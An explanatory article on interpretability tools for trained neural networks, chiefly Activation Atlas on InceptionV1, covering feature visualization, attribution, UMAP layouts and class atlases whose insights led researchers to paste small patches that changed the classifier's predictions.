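# Interactive tools for inspecting trained neural networks: Activation Atlas, Summit, NeuroCartography and the What-If Tool

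## What the four tools look at, and the background needed to follow them

Activation Atlas, Summit, NeuroCartography and the What-If Tool are interactive programs for inspecting trained machine-learning models, mainly neural networks. Researchers at Google, OpenAI and Georgia Tech built them between 2018 and 2021. A neural network is a program that learns from examples. Training adjusts its numerical weights, often millions of them, until its outputs mostly match the right answers. Training doesn't produce an explanation of what the weights do, so researchers in the field of interpretability try to find one.

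Suppose an image classifier, a network that assigns each photograph to one class from a fixed list, correctly labels a picture of a yellow-brown fish "tench", and we want to know why. Activation Atlas would map what one layer of the network responds to, and the regions that favour "tench" would stand out. Summit would draw a graph of the neurons most active for tench photographs and the strongest links between them. In *SUMMIT*, Hohman, Park and colleagues (2019) found a feature for hands holding a fish in that graph. NeuroCartography would show groups of neurons that detect the same thing, and how the groups in one layer feed those in the next. The What-If Tool would let a user change the input and see how the prediction changes, but it would not show anything inside the network.

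The What-If Tool is a black-box tool, so it uses only a model's inputs and outputs. The other three read activations, the numbers that units inside the network output as an image passes through. In *The What-If Tool*, Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues (2019) explain that they chose the black-box design because users cannot always access a model's internals, and a tool that doesn't need them works with almost any model. Showing the internals would also have required users to write code for each model, an idea that participants in the early usability studies generally liked less. The drawback is that a black-box tool mostly tests changes that somebody has thought of making. A user can crop out the angler's hands and compare the scores, but may never try this without already suspecting that the hands matter. A display of the activations can prompt that suspicion, though the user still has to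 change the input to confirm that the hands affect the prediction.

### From photograph to class in InceptionV1

All three internal tools were demonstrated on InceptionV1, an image classifier that Szegedy, Liu and colleagues introduced as GoogLeNet in *Going deeper with convolutions* (2014). It won the classification task of that year's ImageNet challenge, a yearly image-recognition competition. Hohman and colleagues put its top-5 accuracy at 89.5%, meaning that the right class is among its five highest-scoring ones for that share of images. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, a 2018 article whose methods Activation Atlas extends, uses this network "because its neurons seem unusually semantically meaningful". A method that gives clear pictures on InceptionV1 may therefore give muddier ones on other networks.

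InceptionV1 was trained on the part of the ImageNet photograph collection used in the ImageNet challenge. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes, with 732 to 1,300 images per class, plus 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The organizers gathered candidate images through image search engines and paid online workers to vote on whether each one contained the object in question. They checked 1,500 test images by hand and found five wrong labels.

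The classes are skewed towards dogs, with 120 breeds among them, so training rewards attention to small differences in ears and snouts. Each picture also has a single label for the whole scene, which doesn't mark which pixels show the labelled object, and the workers were told to accept pictures however cluttered they were. If many of the tench photographs show anglers holding the fish, hands become a useful clue alongside fins, and nothing in the training favours fins over hands.

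The network takes in a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, with red, green and blue values for each pixel. Its first layer has 64 filters. A filter is a small grid of learned weights, 7 by 7 pixels in this layer. To apply a filter to a patch of the picture, the network multiplies each value in the patch by the matching weight, adds up the products and replaces a negative total with zero. The result is the filter's activation at that patch. Sliding the filter across the picture two pixels at a time produces a grid of 112 by 112 activations, called the filter's activation map. In the papers on these tools, "neuron" and "channel" both refer to such a filter.

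Later layers do the same with the activation maps of the layer before. Most of them sit in nine modules, each of which runs filters of several sizes side by side and stacks all their maps together. Interpretability researchers treat the outputs of these modules as the main layers and name them mixed3a to mixed5b. At two points between modules the network halves the height and width of the grid, so each later position covers a larger part of the picture. The design that Szegedy and colleagues published has these dimensions:

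| Layer | Grid of positions | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| mixed3a | 28 × 28 | 256 |
| mixed3b | 28 × 28 | 480 |
| mixed4a, mixed4b, mixed4c | 14 × 14 | 512 each |
| mixed4d | 14 × 14 | 528 |
| mixed4e | 14 × 14 | 832 |
| mixed5a | 7 × 7 | 832 |
| mixed5b | 7 × 7 | 1,024 |

For a single photograph, mixed4c alone outputs 196 × 512 = 100,352 activations. They can be arranged in a block, with image positions along two sides and neurons along the third. The slice for one neuron is that neuron's activation map. The column at one position is an activation vector, 512 numbers that together record what the network detected in that part of the image. Activation Atlas works with the columns, while Summit and NeuroCartography start from the slices.

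After mixed5b, the network averages each of the 1,024 maps over its 49 positions and then computes a weighted sum of the averages for each class. These 1,000 sums are the logits. Finally, the softmax raises the number *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, which gives probabilities that add up to one. With only two classes, logits of 2 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12, and logits of 5 and 3 give the same probabilities. A class's probability can also rise just because the logits of other classes fall, so researchers who want to know what counts as evidence for a class usually look at its logit.

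### Feature visualization

An activation on its own is a number without a unit. When Google (2018) announced *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, it gave "neuron 538 fired a little bit" as an example of a readout that helps nobody, not even experts. Feature visualization adds a picture to the neuron, so the readout can become "the floppy ear detector fired".

The picture comes from optimizing the input while the network's weights stay fixed. The method described in *Feature Visualization* (2017) starts from an image of random noise. The program computes how the chosen neuron's activation would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker, adjusts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats. Without constraints, this process tends to produce a dense, meaningless pattern that activates the neuron strongly but resembles nothing in a photograph.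 Researchers suppress such patterns by adding constraints, for instance by randomly shifting, rotating or rescaling the image a little before each step, so that only shapes that still activate the neuron after these changes build up. The finished picture therefore depends on the constraints as well as the neuron.

Optimizing an image helps separate what excites a neuron from what merely accompanies it in photographs, although collecting the photographs that excite the neuron most would be simpler. However, a single optimized image may show only part of what a neuron responds to. For neuron 143 of mixed4a, *Feature Visualization* reports a first image with eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the neuron detected the tops of dogs' heads. When the researchers optimized several images at once and rewarded them for differing, some had no eyes, and fur texture seemed a better description.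 Real photographs broadly supported this description, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

The target can be a single neuron, a logit, or a direction, which is a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. When the target is a whole activation vector, the technique is called feature inversion, and the result is a picture of what the network registered at one position of one image. Later experiments tested whether such pictures give people a correct idea of a network.

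### Attribution

A neuron can be strongly active and still have little to do with the answer. Attribution estimates how much it contributed. The simple version in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, which Activation Atlas also uses, multiplies the neuron's activation by the gradient, the rate at which the class's logit rises as that activation rises:

attribution of neuron *i* to class *c* = *aᵢ* × ∂logit*₍c₎*/∂*aᵢ*

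Suppose a layer has just two neurons at some position, one for scales with an activation of 3 and one for fur with an activation of 2. Each extra unit of activation in the scales neuron raises the tench logit by 0.5, and each extra unit in the fur neuron lowers it by 0.2. The attributions are 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 and 2 × (−0.2) = −0.4, so the position's total attribution to "tench" is 1.1.

This arithmetic is exact at mixed5b, because only an average and a weighted sum lie between the activations and the logits. At earlier layers it is an approximation, and sometimes a poor one. For example, a later layer might pass on only the amount by which the two activations together exceed 4, and this amount might be the logit. If the activations are 3 and 2, the logit is 1. It rises by one for each extra unit of either activation, so the formula gives attributions of 3 and 2. But switching off either neuron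 would lower the logit by only 1, because it cannot fall below zero. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* says that there are many ways to compute attribution, that none is clearly right, and that there is reason to think all of them are somewhat wrong.

### Neurons with several meanings

Labelling neurons one at a time works well only if each has one meaning, but many are polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated things. The standard example, discussed in *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), is neuron 55 of mixed4e, which responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The optimized images show whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets as separate items, so the neuron is not detecting some subtle resemblance between cats and cars. Olah and colleagues suspect that the network is saving space. They found a neuron in mixed4c that detects cars, and saw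 that the next layer spreads this feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. This arrangement, called superposition, lets a layer hold more features than it has neurons, and later layers can still tell cars and dogs apart as long as the two seldom appear together.

It also makes connections hard to read. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the connection between them could relate any of 25 pairs of meanings.

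Since about 2023 the usual remedy has been the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to convert an activation vector into a longer list of numbers, almost all of them zero, and to rebuild the original vector from that list. Each entry in the list corresponds to a direction in the layer, and these directions are often easier to interpret than neurons. The four tools were built before this method was available. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) applied it to the early layers of that network, where it split some polysemantic neurons into cleaner parts and revealed features that were not visible from neurons alone.

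### From single images to a whole model

By 2018, a researcher could take one photograph, display what each layer had detected in it and estimate which detections contributed to the network's answer. The difficulty was the number of neurons and images. InceptionV1 has around 10,000 neurons, according to the online journal Distill, and its training set has more than a million images. Hohman and colleagues observe that explanations of single images become tiresome after a handful, and that a user who wants to know what the network associates with a whole class has to compare many of them and find the common elements by hand. Even for one image, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* estimates that going through all the neurons with a slight effect on the output would take hours. The article shortens the work by merging neurons and positions into a few groups, but the groups apply only to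 the image they were made from.

Going through the neurons instead of the images would in principle cover the whole network. But Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, doubt that it would explain much, because networks rarely use neurons in isolation. They compare neurons to the letters of the alphabet. All English words are made of 26 letters, but a list of the letters gives little idea of what people can say with them. Park, Das and colleagues (2021), in *NeuroCartography*, similarly argue that studying individual neurons can miss how several of them encode one concept together. All three internal tools therefore pool activations over many images. Pooling always discards something, so what users can find depends largely on what each tool averages or counts.

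An overview also has to fit on a screen, but an activation vector from mixed4c is a point in 512 dimensions, and no flat drawing can preserve all the distances between a million such points. Two methods, t-SNE (from 2008) and UMAP (from 2018), give up most of the distances to keep neighbours together. *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes how each works. t-SNE computes how similar every pair of points is in the original space and in the flat layout, and moves the points in the layout until the two sets of similarities agree as closely as possible. UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbours in the original space, then searches for a layout that reproduces these links.

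Both are good at showing which points belong together and which are outliers, but neither reliably preserves the distance between clusters or how tightly packed a cluster is. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) ran t-SNE on two clusters, one ten times as spread out as the other, and the plot showed them at about the same size. They also ran it on 500 points of random noise with perplexity set low, at 2, and the plot showed distinct clumps that weren't in the data. Perplexity is a setting that roughly expresses how many close neighbours each point should have. So two points side by side on a map of activations are probably similar, but the size of a cluster or the width of the gap between clusters may mean nothing.

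## Activation Atlas: a map of what one layer represents

An activation atlas is a flat map of the activation vectors in one layer of a network. Small pictures cover the map, and each shows roughly what the vectors at that spot respond to. The idea grew out of a display for single photographs in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. That display applies feature inversion to the activation vector at every position of a layer and arranges the resulting pictures in the same grid, so the picture at the position of a dog's ear shows what the layer detected there. Carter and colleagues, from Google and OpenAI, wanted an equivalent for a million photographs, so they had to sort the vectors and merge similar ones.

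### From a million photographs to a grid of pictures

To make an atlas of mixed4c, the program runs a million random photographs from the ImageNet training set through InceptionV1. From each photograph, it keeps the activation vector at one random position, avoiding the edges of the grid, where outputs are less reliable because filters reach past the border of the picture. Keeping all 196 positions would give 196 million vectors, many of them nearly the same because neighbouring positions cover overlapping parts of a photograph. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2020) uses the same sampling method to get a representative set of vectors that fits in memory.

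UMAP then lays the vectors out on a plane. The team released a notebook, *Simple Activation Atlas*, that reproduces the method on 100,000 vectors from mixed4c. In its code, UMAP compares vectors by angle and ignores their length, so a faint and a strong response to the same thing land close together. It uses 20 neighbours for each vector and sets the minimum distance between points on the plane to 0.01, so that similar vectors can pack tightly. *Better Models, Faster Training* (2026), a paper on models of single cells, instead sets the minimum distance to 0.5 to spread the points out.

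Next, the program draws a grid over the plane, 20 by 20 cells in the notebook. Cells hold 250 vectors on average, but some are crowded and others almost empty. The notebook leaves a cell blank if it holds ten vectors or fewer. For each remaining cell, the program averages the vectors entry by entry.

Finally, feature inversion turns each average into a picture. Over 512 steps, the notebook optimizes an image 80 pixels wide so that its activations at the centre of the layer's grid resemble the average. The averaged vectors came from different positions in their photographs, so the picture doesn't show where in a scene the feature usually appears.

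In some displays, the size of a picture also depends on how many vectors its cell holds. These counts depend on the photographs as much as on the network. Many random positions fall on dogs, for instance, because ImageNet has so many dog classes. A large animal region on the map therefore doesn't mean that a large share of the layer's neurons represent animals.

### Why the pictures match angle more than length

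Feature inversion needs a score for how well an image matches its target. Let *v* be the average vector of a cell, and *h* the vector that the image currently produces. The usual score is the dot product *h* · *v*: multiply each entry of *h* by the matching entry of *v* and add up the results. Carter and colleagues maximize a different quantity:

(*h* · *v*)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖*h*‖ ‖*v*‖)ⁿ

Here ‖*h*‖ is the length of *h*, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Dividing *h* · *v* by the two lengths gives the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The formula is therefore the dot product multiplied by the cosine raised to the power *n*. The notebook sets *n* to 4.

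Suppose a layer has only two neurons, one for fur and one for grass, and the average for some cell is *v* = (3, 4), which has length 5. Three candidate images would score as follows:

| Image | *h* | Dot product | Cosine | Score with *n* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur and grass | (3, 4) | 25 | 1 | 25 |
| Very strong fur, no grass | (10, 0) | 30 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| Faint fur and grass | (0.3, 0.4) | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 |

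The dot product alone would choose the image with only fur, although the cell contains more grass than fur. Under the atlas's formula, that image would need to be more than six times as strong to score as high as the first one. Neighbouring cells often contain the same features and differ mainly in the amount of each, so without this correction many of them could get the same picture.

The cosine alone would not work either, because it gives the first and last images the same score. Hamblin, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), who adopt the formula for their own experiments in *Optimizing For Possible Feature Combinations in Discriminative Vision Models*, note that an image could activate the neurons in the right proportions but only barely. Multiplying by the dot product also rewards strength, so doubling the length of *h* doubles the score.

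The notebook also "whitens" the target to correct for neurons that are strong in general or tend to be active together. It computes a matrix of the average product of every pair of neurons' activations, then multiplies *v* by the inverse of that matrix. For example, if two neurons' squared activations average 100 and 1, and we ignore how they vary together, a target of (10, 1) becomes (0.1, 1). A neuron that is strong almost everywhere then no longer contributes most of the optimization's score. Carter and colleagues found that whitening can improve the pictures, but say they don't fully understand why.

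They made these choices partly by looking at the results. That is reasonable for a display that people have to read, but a clear picture is then partly the product of tuning, so it can't by itself show that the network has a clear concept.

### How each cell gets its class label

Each cell's label is calculated separately. The program estimates each sampled vector's effect on all 1,000 logits by multiplying activations by gradients, averages these estimates over the cell, and displays the class with the highest average.

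The atlas adjusts the gradients at InceptionV1's max pooling layers, which keep only the largest activation in each small patch of an activation map. If a patch contains activations of 5 and 4.9, the exact gradient gives all the credit to the 5, and a tiny change in the photograph could shift that credit to the other position. The atlas instead shares the credit in proportion to the activations, as *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* describes. The resulting attributions are less noisy, though they are no longer based on the network's true gradient.

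Averaging also removes context. A patch of water might raise the "fireboat" logit a lot in a photograph with a ship's crane and very little in a photograph of a beach, but the cell gives both the same average. In early layers the averages are very small and the top class is fairly arbitrary, because a texture is weak evidence for any class until later layers combine it with other features. Carter and colleagues call some of the labels "somewhat chaotic" even in mixed4c.

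A cell therefore carries a picture of an average vector and a label that summarizes what many individual vectors contributed in their own photographs. Neither tests what would happen if the feature were absent. *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion* (2026) describes an experiment that does. For 16 correctly classified bird photographs per model, the researchers picked the neurons that contributed most to the prediction and used feature inversion to make pictures of them. Separately, they intervened on the same neurons and measured how the prediction changed. They treat only the intervention as causal evidence, and warn that a measured effect doesn't mean every visible structure in a picture has a nameable meaning.

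### What the mixed4c atlas shows

Mixed4c is about halfway through the network. The top left of its atlas shows eyes, noses and fur combined in various ways into animal heads. These differ somewhat by type of animal, but most look like parts of a generic mammal rather than a particular species. Further down, the atlas shows different kinds of fur and the backs of four-legged animals, then legs and feet standing on various surfaces. Below the feet, it shows only the ground, with labels such as "sandbar", "doormat" and "ant".

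The sandy and rocky ground gradually turns into beaches and then open water, seen from above and below the surface. Many of the labels here are sea animals, such as "starfish" and "stingray", although the pictures show no animals. The network apparently uses water as evidence for the animals that people photograph in it. It also barely distinguishes between kinds of water at this stage, since "lakeside" and "hippopotamus" appear among the sea animals.

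The opposite side of the map shows many variations of text, which would help with classes like "menu", "web site" and "book jacket". People appear above the text. ImageNet has very few classes for people, but many of its photographs include them, and the labels in this region are for things people use, wear or do, such as "hammer", "flute", "bow tie" and "basketball". The layer has learned to detect people because they are useful clues to other classes.

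The skin in these pictures is nearly all the same colour. Carter and colleagues suspect this reflects the photographs in the training data. The averaging may also contribute, since each cell combines the activations for all the people in it into a single vector.

Round food lies back towards the left, sorted mostly by colour, with labels such as "lemon", "orange" and "fig". Other parts of the map contain leaves, and Google's announcement of the atlas highlights a region of buildings and bridges.

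Carter and colleagues also found paths across the map along which the pictures change gradually. Along one path through the fruit region, the size and number of pieces change. Another runs from a single person to a crowd. In the plant region, one path seems to follow how blurred the foliage is. The researchers speculate that the network could use blur to estimate size, because a close-up of an insect usually has a more blurred background than a photograph of a monkey. But they drew these paths on the finished two-dimensional map, and a smooth line there may correspond to abrupt jumps in the layer's 512 dimensions. A path can suggest that the layer represents blur or crowd size, but confirming this for blur would require varying the blur in actual photographs and checking whether the activations change steadily.

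OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases* says that the method "worked better than we anticipated" and that the results strongly suggest that activations can be meaningful to people. This seems fair for mixed4c, because the program had no labels marking which photographs showed water or people, yet it arranged the regions in an order that makes sense to a viewer. The atlas is weaker evidence about networks in general, since InceptionV1 seems unusually easy to interpret.

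### From textures to objects

Atlases of other layers show how the network builds up its classes. For "cabbage", the relevant part of mixed3b contains green textures that could belong to many things. In mixed4c the pictures clearly show leaves, though of no particular plant. By mixed5b, the last layer before the logits, the leaves curl into balls and look like cabbages. This progression is expected from the network's design.

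Whole regions of the atlas become more specific in later layers. Mixed4a has a vague area of mammal-like pictures. By mixed4b, animals and people have separated, with some fruit and other food between them, and from mixed4c to mixed4e these regions split into smaller, more specific "peninsulas". Fabrics with similar textures are next to each other in mixed4b, while later layers show particular items of clothing. In mixed5a, menus, crossword puzzles and rulers have separate places, a distinction that seems to build on the text and pattern detectors in mixed4b.

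Some features of the later layers are combinations of earlier ones. Sand and water are in different places in the mixed4c atlas, and both count strongly towards "sandbar". In mixed5b, a single cell shows the two together. A combined detector is plausible, because a position in mixed5b covers enough of a photograph to include both sides of a shoreline. But the picture alone can't establish that one exists, because UMAP could have put separate sand and water vectors into the same cell, and their average could have produced a similar picture.

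### Fireboats and streetcars

A full atlas shows too much for someone who wants to know how the network recognizes one class. Carter and colleagues therefore added a view that sets the opacity of each cell's picture by its attribution to a chosen class. Cells that contribute a lot stay clearly visible, and those that contribute very little or count against the class become transparent. These attributions are exact in mixed5b and approximate in earlier layers.

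Activation Atlas uses the class "fireboat", a ship that sprays water on fires, as an example. The mixed5b atlas corresponds closely to the final classes, as expected for a layer so near the output. In mixed4d, three layers earlier, the visible cells form separate clusters that look like parts of a fireboat scene: windows, a crane and water. This layer doesn't have to represent a whole fireboat, because later layers can combine these parts into one.

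The windows were stronger evidence for "streetcar" than for "fireboat". To see how the network could still tell the classes apart, the researchers displayed the mixed4d atlas for each class and compared four areas: the three from the fireboat and one more that matters for streetcars. The classes share the windows but differ in their surroundings. Example photographs supported this, since a background of buildings or water easily distinguishes a streetcar from a fireboat.

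Suppose, with made-up numbers, that windows add 2 to the "fireboat" logit and 3 to the "streetcar" logit, while water adds 2 to "fireboat" and subtracts 1 from "streetcar". Windows alone favour "streetcar" by 3 to 2, but windows and water together favour "fireboat" by 4 to 2. A cell can therefore support classes other than the one on its label, which names only the class with the highest average.

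The comparison explains how the network could separate the two classes, but the researchers say they cherry-picked the areas for brevity. They also did not test the explanation, for example by painting out the crane and measuring the logit. They did run similar tests on other pairs of classes by pasting small images into photographs.

The example shows why it helps to look at a middle layer. The mixed4d view suggests that the network may be more likely to classify a vehicle with many windows as a fireboat when there is water around it, which can be tested. Someone who looked only at mixed5b could conclude simply that the network has a fireboat detector.

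### What the sample leaves out

*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* lists the method's weaknesses, including that an atlas can only contain activations that occurred in the sample. Carter and colleagues used the training photographs because they wanted to know what the network had learned to recognize. They suggest that making an atlas from other photographs, which would show which of the learned features occur in them, could be a way to inspect an unfamiliar collection of images.

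The sample also has to be large enough. The Activation Atlas paper generally uses a million activations and reports that 100,000 were often sufficient, but it gives no measurements to support this. The claim probably holds better for broad regions than for rare details. A million photographs include about 1,000 from each class. If a detail fills just one of the 144 inner positions of mixed4c in every photograph of its class, sampling one random position per photograph will hit it about seven times in a million photographs, and most likely not at all in 100,000. Even seven activations would be lost in the average of whatever cell they fell in, or leave the cell blank if they were alone there. A detail's absence from an atlas is therefore weak evidence that the network has not learned it.

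Combinations of features are even harder to inspect. A layer with 512 neurons has 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, ways of switching them on and off, even ignoring how strong each activation is. Sampling makes this manageable by keeping only combinations that occur in real photographs. But the authors write that atlases "completely lose the original compositional structure", so the map doesn't show which parts make up a combination or what other mixtures of those parts would look like.

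A user cannot tell from a gap in an atlas whether the network is unable to represent a combination of neuron activations or has just not been shown it. Hamblin and colleagues tested pairs of neurons in InceptionV1 by optimizing images towards 60 different mixtures of each pair, with the same angle-weighted formula. Two neurons in an early layer respond to stripes in opposite orientations. They were rarely active together in ImageNet photographs, and even optimization had great difficulty producing an image that activated both. Other pairs also tended not to be active together in photographs, but optimization could combine them without this difficulty. Both kinds of pair would leave a gap in an atlas.

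Carter and colleagues thought that matrix factorization, which rewrites a large table of activations as mixtures of a few components, might help. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* later took this approach. It collects activation vectors in the same way as the atlas but looks for a set of directions that can be added together, comparing matrix factorization with several other methods. The result is a list of directions with no map, so it preserves the combinations but loses the overview of which ones are common.

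### Averages, grid size and clustering

A cell's average may not resemble any vector that went into it. If half the vectors in a cell are (4, 0), representing only fur, and half are (0, 4), representing only grass, the average is (2, 2). Feature inversion would produce an image of fur and grass together, although no photograph in the cell contained both. UMAP makes this less likely by placing similar vectors near each other, but the grid lines don't follow the boundaries between groups, so one cell can include vectors from two groups.

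An alternative is to group the vectors in their original 512 dimensions, without first placing them on a plane. The k-means algorithm assigns each vector to the nearest of a fixed number of centres, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats. Carter and colleagues acknowledge that these centres are by definition close to clusters of real activations, which the grid doesn't guarantee. They tried k-means, a version of it that compares angles, and DBSCAN, which looks for densely packed groups, but judged the resulting pictures "subjectively worse and less interpretable" than those from the grid.

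The grid also makes zooming possible, because the program can divide each cell into smaller ones and average again without moving anything. With k-means, going from 400 groups to 1,600 could rearrange all of them. This stability is a real advantage for exploring a layer. The appearance of the pictures is a much weaker argument, because the purpose is to show what the network represents, and a blend that never occurred can still make an attractive picture. The researchers left open which approach is better.

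Choosing the cell size is like choosing the bar width in a histogram. Large cells average out unusual features, while small cells produce too many pictures to look through, each averaged from fewer vectors. Some published displays use smaller cells as the user zooms in, so the user can check whether a feature is still there at a finer scale.

The layout depends on settings too. Carter and colleagues consider both UMAP and t-SNE reasonable and note that they could give different results. The code in *Simple Activation Atlas* leaves UMAP's random seed unset, so running it twice on the same vectors can produce two different maps. Readers can reasonably trust a region more if it appears under several settings.

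### Comparing layers and models

Positions in one atlas don't correspond to positions in another, because UMAP keeps similar vectors together but doesn't fix where each group appears on the plane. *CytoNet* (2025), which uses UMAP to display a model of brain tissue, also notes that the axes have an arbitrary orientation. Someone who follows animals from mixed4a to mixed4e has to find the animal region again in each atlas, and there are no links from a cell in one layer to the cells it feeds in the next. The account of sand and water merging for "sandbar" therefore comes from comparing pictures, without tracing the connections between them.

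For the same reason, atlases are not much use for comparing models. A region may have moved because the model changed or just because the layout did. Carter and colleagues write that it is hard to learn anything from the atlases of two slightly different networks, and that the method is therefore inadequate for researchers who want to improve a model step by step.

Chris Olah's note *Research: Caricatures* describes a simpler technique that avoids the problem. Olah, who also worked on the atlas, starts from one photograph and optimizes a new image to produce a similar but more extreme pattern of activations in a given layer. Doing this for two models with the same photograph gives two images to compare directly. However, each comparison covers only one photograph, the limitation that atlases were meant to overcome.

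### The released code

The README of Lucid, the group's open-licence toolkit for feature visualization, lists four notebooks that the team released. One collects activations, one makes a simple atlas, one makes atlases of a single class, and one runs the tests with pasted images. The team designed them to run in a web browser on Colab, Google's online notebook service. Carter and colleagues say that making an atlas takes between several minutes and several hours.

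The original software is no longer maintained. The last change to Lucid's code was in February 2023, according to ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects. The owner archived the repository in April 2024, which made it read-only. Lucid depends on version 1 of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. Colab has dropped the command that switched to that version, so the original notebooks no longer run there as written. At least one modified copy of Lucid supports TensorFlow 2.

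Lucent is an independent adaptation of Lucid for the machine-learning library PyTorch. Its developers describe Lucent as "pre-alpha". Its *Notebook Library* includes feature inversion and the grids for single photographs, but no atlas. To make one with Lucent, users have to add the sampling, projection and averaging themselves, and they can use the code in *Simple Activation Atlas* as a template.

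## Class atlases and the hand-made patches that changed predictions

Fading out the cells that matter little to a class, as in the fireboat example, leaves the remaining pictures scattered over a map laid out for all 1,000 classes. Carter and colleagues therefore also made class activation atlases. For each one, they kept only the activation vectors relevant to one class, laid these out on their own map, and then averaged them and made the pictures as in a full atlas. They generally got better layouts for these atlases from t-SNE than from UMAP, and suspect this is because the filtered vectors are much sparser.

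The class atlases in Google's announcement are mostly unsurprising. The one for "red fox" shows pointed ears, white snouts surrounded by red fur, and wooded or snowy backgrounds. The one for "ibex", a wild goat, shows horns and brown fur but also rocky hillsides. These backgrounds are a mild warning that the network may rely on an animal's usual surroundings to identify it. The atlas for "great white shark" shows water and triangular fins but also, more oddly, something that looks like a baseball.

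### Which vectors to keep

The researchers used two filters. One keeps a vector only if it supports the chosen class more than any other class. The other keeps every vector with a large attribution to the chosen class, even if it supports another class more. With made-up attributions, and a cut-off of 1 for the magnitude filter, an atlas for "snorkel" might treat three vectors like this:

| What the vector responds to | Attribution to "snorkel" | Highest attribution to another class | Strongest-class filter | Magnitude filter |
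|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diving mask | 2.0 | 1.5 | keeps it | keeps it |
| Plain blue water | 0.3 | 0.2 | keeps it | drops it |
| Fish | 1.4 | 2.5 | drops it | keeps it |

The strongest-class filter is good at finding weak but characteristic evidence, such as backgrounds. In the snorkel atlas, it kept ocean, underwater scenes and colourful masks. But it misses the fish that often appear with snorkellers, because fish are stronger evidence for other classes than for snorkel.

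Carter and colleagues used the magnitude filter to compare classes. The pictures that led them to the network's mistakes looked like parts of a steam locomotive, a baseball and a plate of noodles. The strongest-class filter would probably have hidden these pictures, because each also strongly supports a third class.

### Two classes on one axis

"Snorkel" and "scuba diver" are easy to confuse, and comparing two separate atlases by eye is hard. The researchers put both classes in one display, where the horizontal position of each vector is a subtraction:

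*x* = attribution to "scuba diver" − attribution to "snorkel"

t-SNE sets only the vertical position, so that similar vectors end up at similar heights. A vector that adds 2 to both logits sits in the middle, at 0. One that adds 2 to "scuba diver" and 0.5 to "snorkel" sits to the right, at 1.5. The horizontal axis therefore has a definite meaning, unlike either axis of an ordinary atlas.

The difference is also the right quantity for predicting mistakes. If the network ranks "snorkel" first and "scuba diver" second, the prediction changes when the "scuba diver" logit exceeds the "snorkel" logit, however high both are. An object that matches a picture on the far right of the display should therefore be a good candidate for causing that change.

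### Steam engines, baseballs and noodles

The snorkel side of the display showed clear tubes and some bird-like creatures. The scuba side showed shark-like creatures and something round, shiny and metallic that also had a strong attribution to "steam locomotive". Carter and colleagues pasted a picture of something similar into a photograph labelled "snorkel", and the top class changed to "scuba diver". The network seems to use its locomotive detectors to recognize divers' air tanks.

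The comparison of "grey whale" with "great white shark" also showed a picture of a baseball again. The vectors behind it supported various ball classes, "baseball" most strongly. The researchers concluded that one detector was responding both to the red stitching on a baseball and to a shark's white teeth and pink inner mouth. Pasting a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale changed the top class to "great white shark", and enlarging the ball changed the top class to "baseball".

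Simple arithmetic could produce both changes. Suppose the logits start at 10 for the whale, 8 for the shark and 3 for the baseball, and a small ball adds 3 to the shark and 5 to the baseball. The shark now leads with 11, against 10 for the whale and 8 for the baseball. If a bigger ball has three times the effect, the baseball leads with 18, against 17 for the shark.

Carter and colleagues call such detectors "multi-use" features. These features differ somewhat from the neuron that responds to both cats and cars. Cats and cars have no obvious resemblance, but stitching looks like a shark's mouth if one ignores their surroundings.

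Comparing woks with frying pans revealed another kind of mistake. The network had learned some sensible differences. According to OpenAI, it treats frying pans as more squarish and woks as rounder and deeper. But noodles also appeared on the wok side of the display. Pasting noodles into a photograph of a frying pan lowered the frying pan score, though by less than the earlier patches had lowered the scores of their original classes. This fits the noodles' position closer to the middle of the display.

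Here the detector probably identifies the noodles correctly. The researchers suspect that the training set has more photographs of noodles in woks than in frying pans. OpenAI compares the mistake to problems of fairness and bias, where a model also relies on something that often accompanies the right answer. More photographs of noodles in frying pans might fix this, but it's less clear that more photographs of whales would train the network to distinguish stitching from teeth.

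### Ten patches on a thousand photographs

One altered photograph is weak evidence, so the team made ten patches for each pair of classes and tried them on 1,000 training photographs of the original class. The patches changed the prediction to the intended class in about 40% of photographs. The rate rose to about 50% when the researchers chose the best of the four corners and the most effective patch size.

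The lower figure is the better guide to how strong the patches are, because choosing the position helps almost any patch. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi, 2025) measured this effect for patches that other researchers had optimized to fool networks. One patch, 50 pixels wide on a 224-by-224-pixel photograph, made the classifier ResNet-50 err on 39% of images when placed at random. For 84% of images, at least one position on a dense grid caused an error. The study counted any wrong answer and tried far more than four positions, so the gap between random and best positions should be smaller for the atlas patches.

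Success rates also varied much more between patches than the averages show. OpenAI reports that noodles in a corner fooled the network 45% of the time and that some other hand-made patches did so up to 93% of the time. Many of the remaining patches must have done much worse.

A patch could also work just by covering part of the whale, so Carter and colleagues compared each one with a patch of random noise. That control is sensible, but sharks are probably the network's second choice for many whale photographs, so perhaps any conspicuous object would change its prediction. A stricter control would use patches of ordinary objects that the display places near the middle. The noodles come close to this, and their weaker effect is encouraging, but they are only one case.

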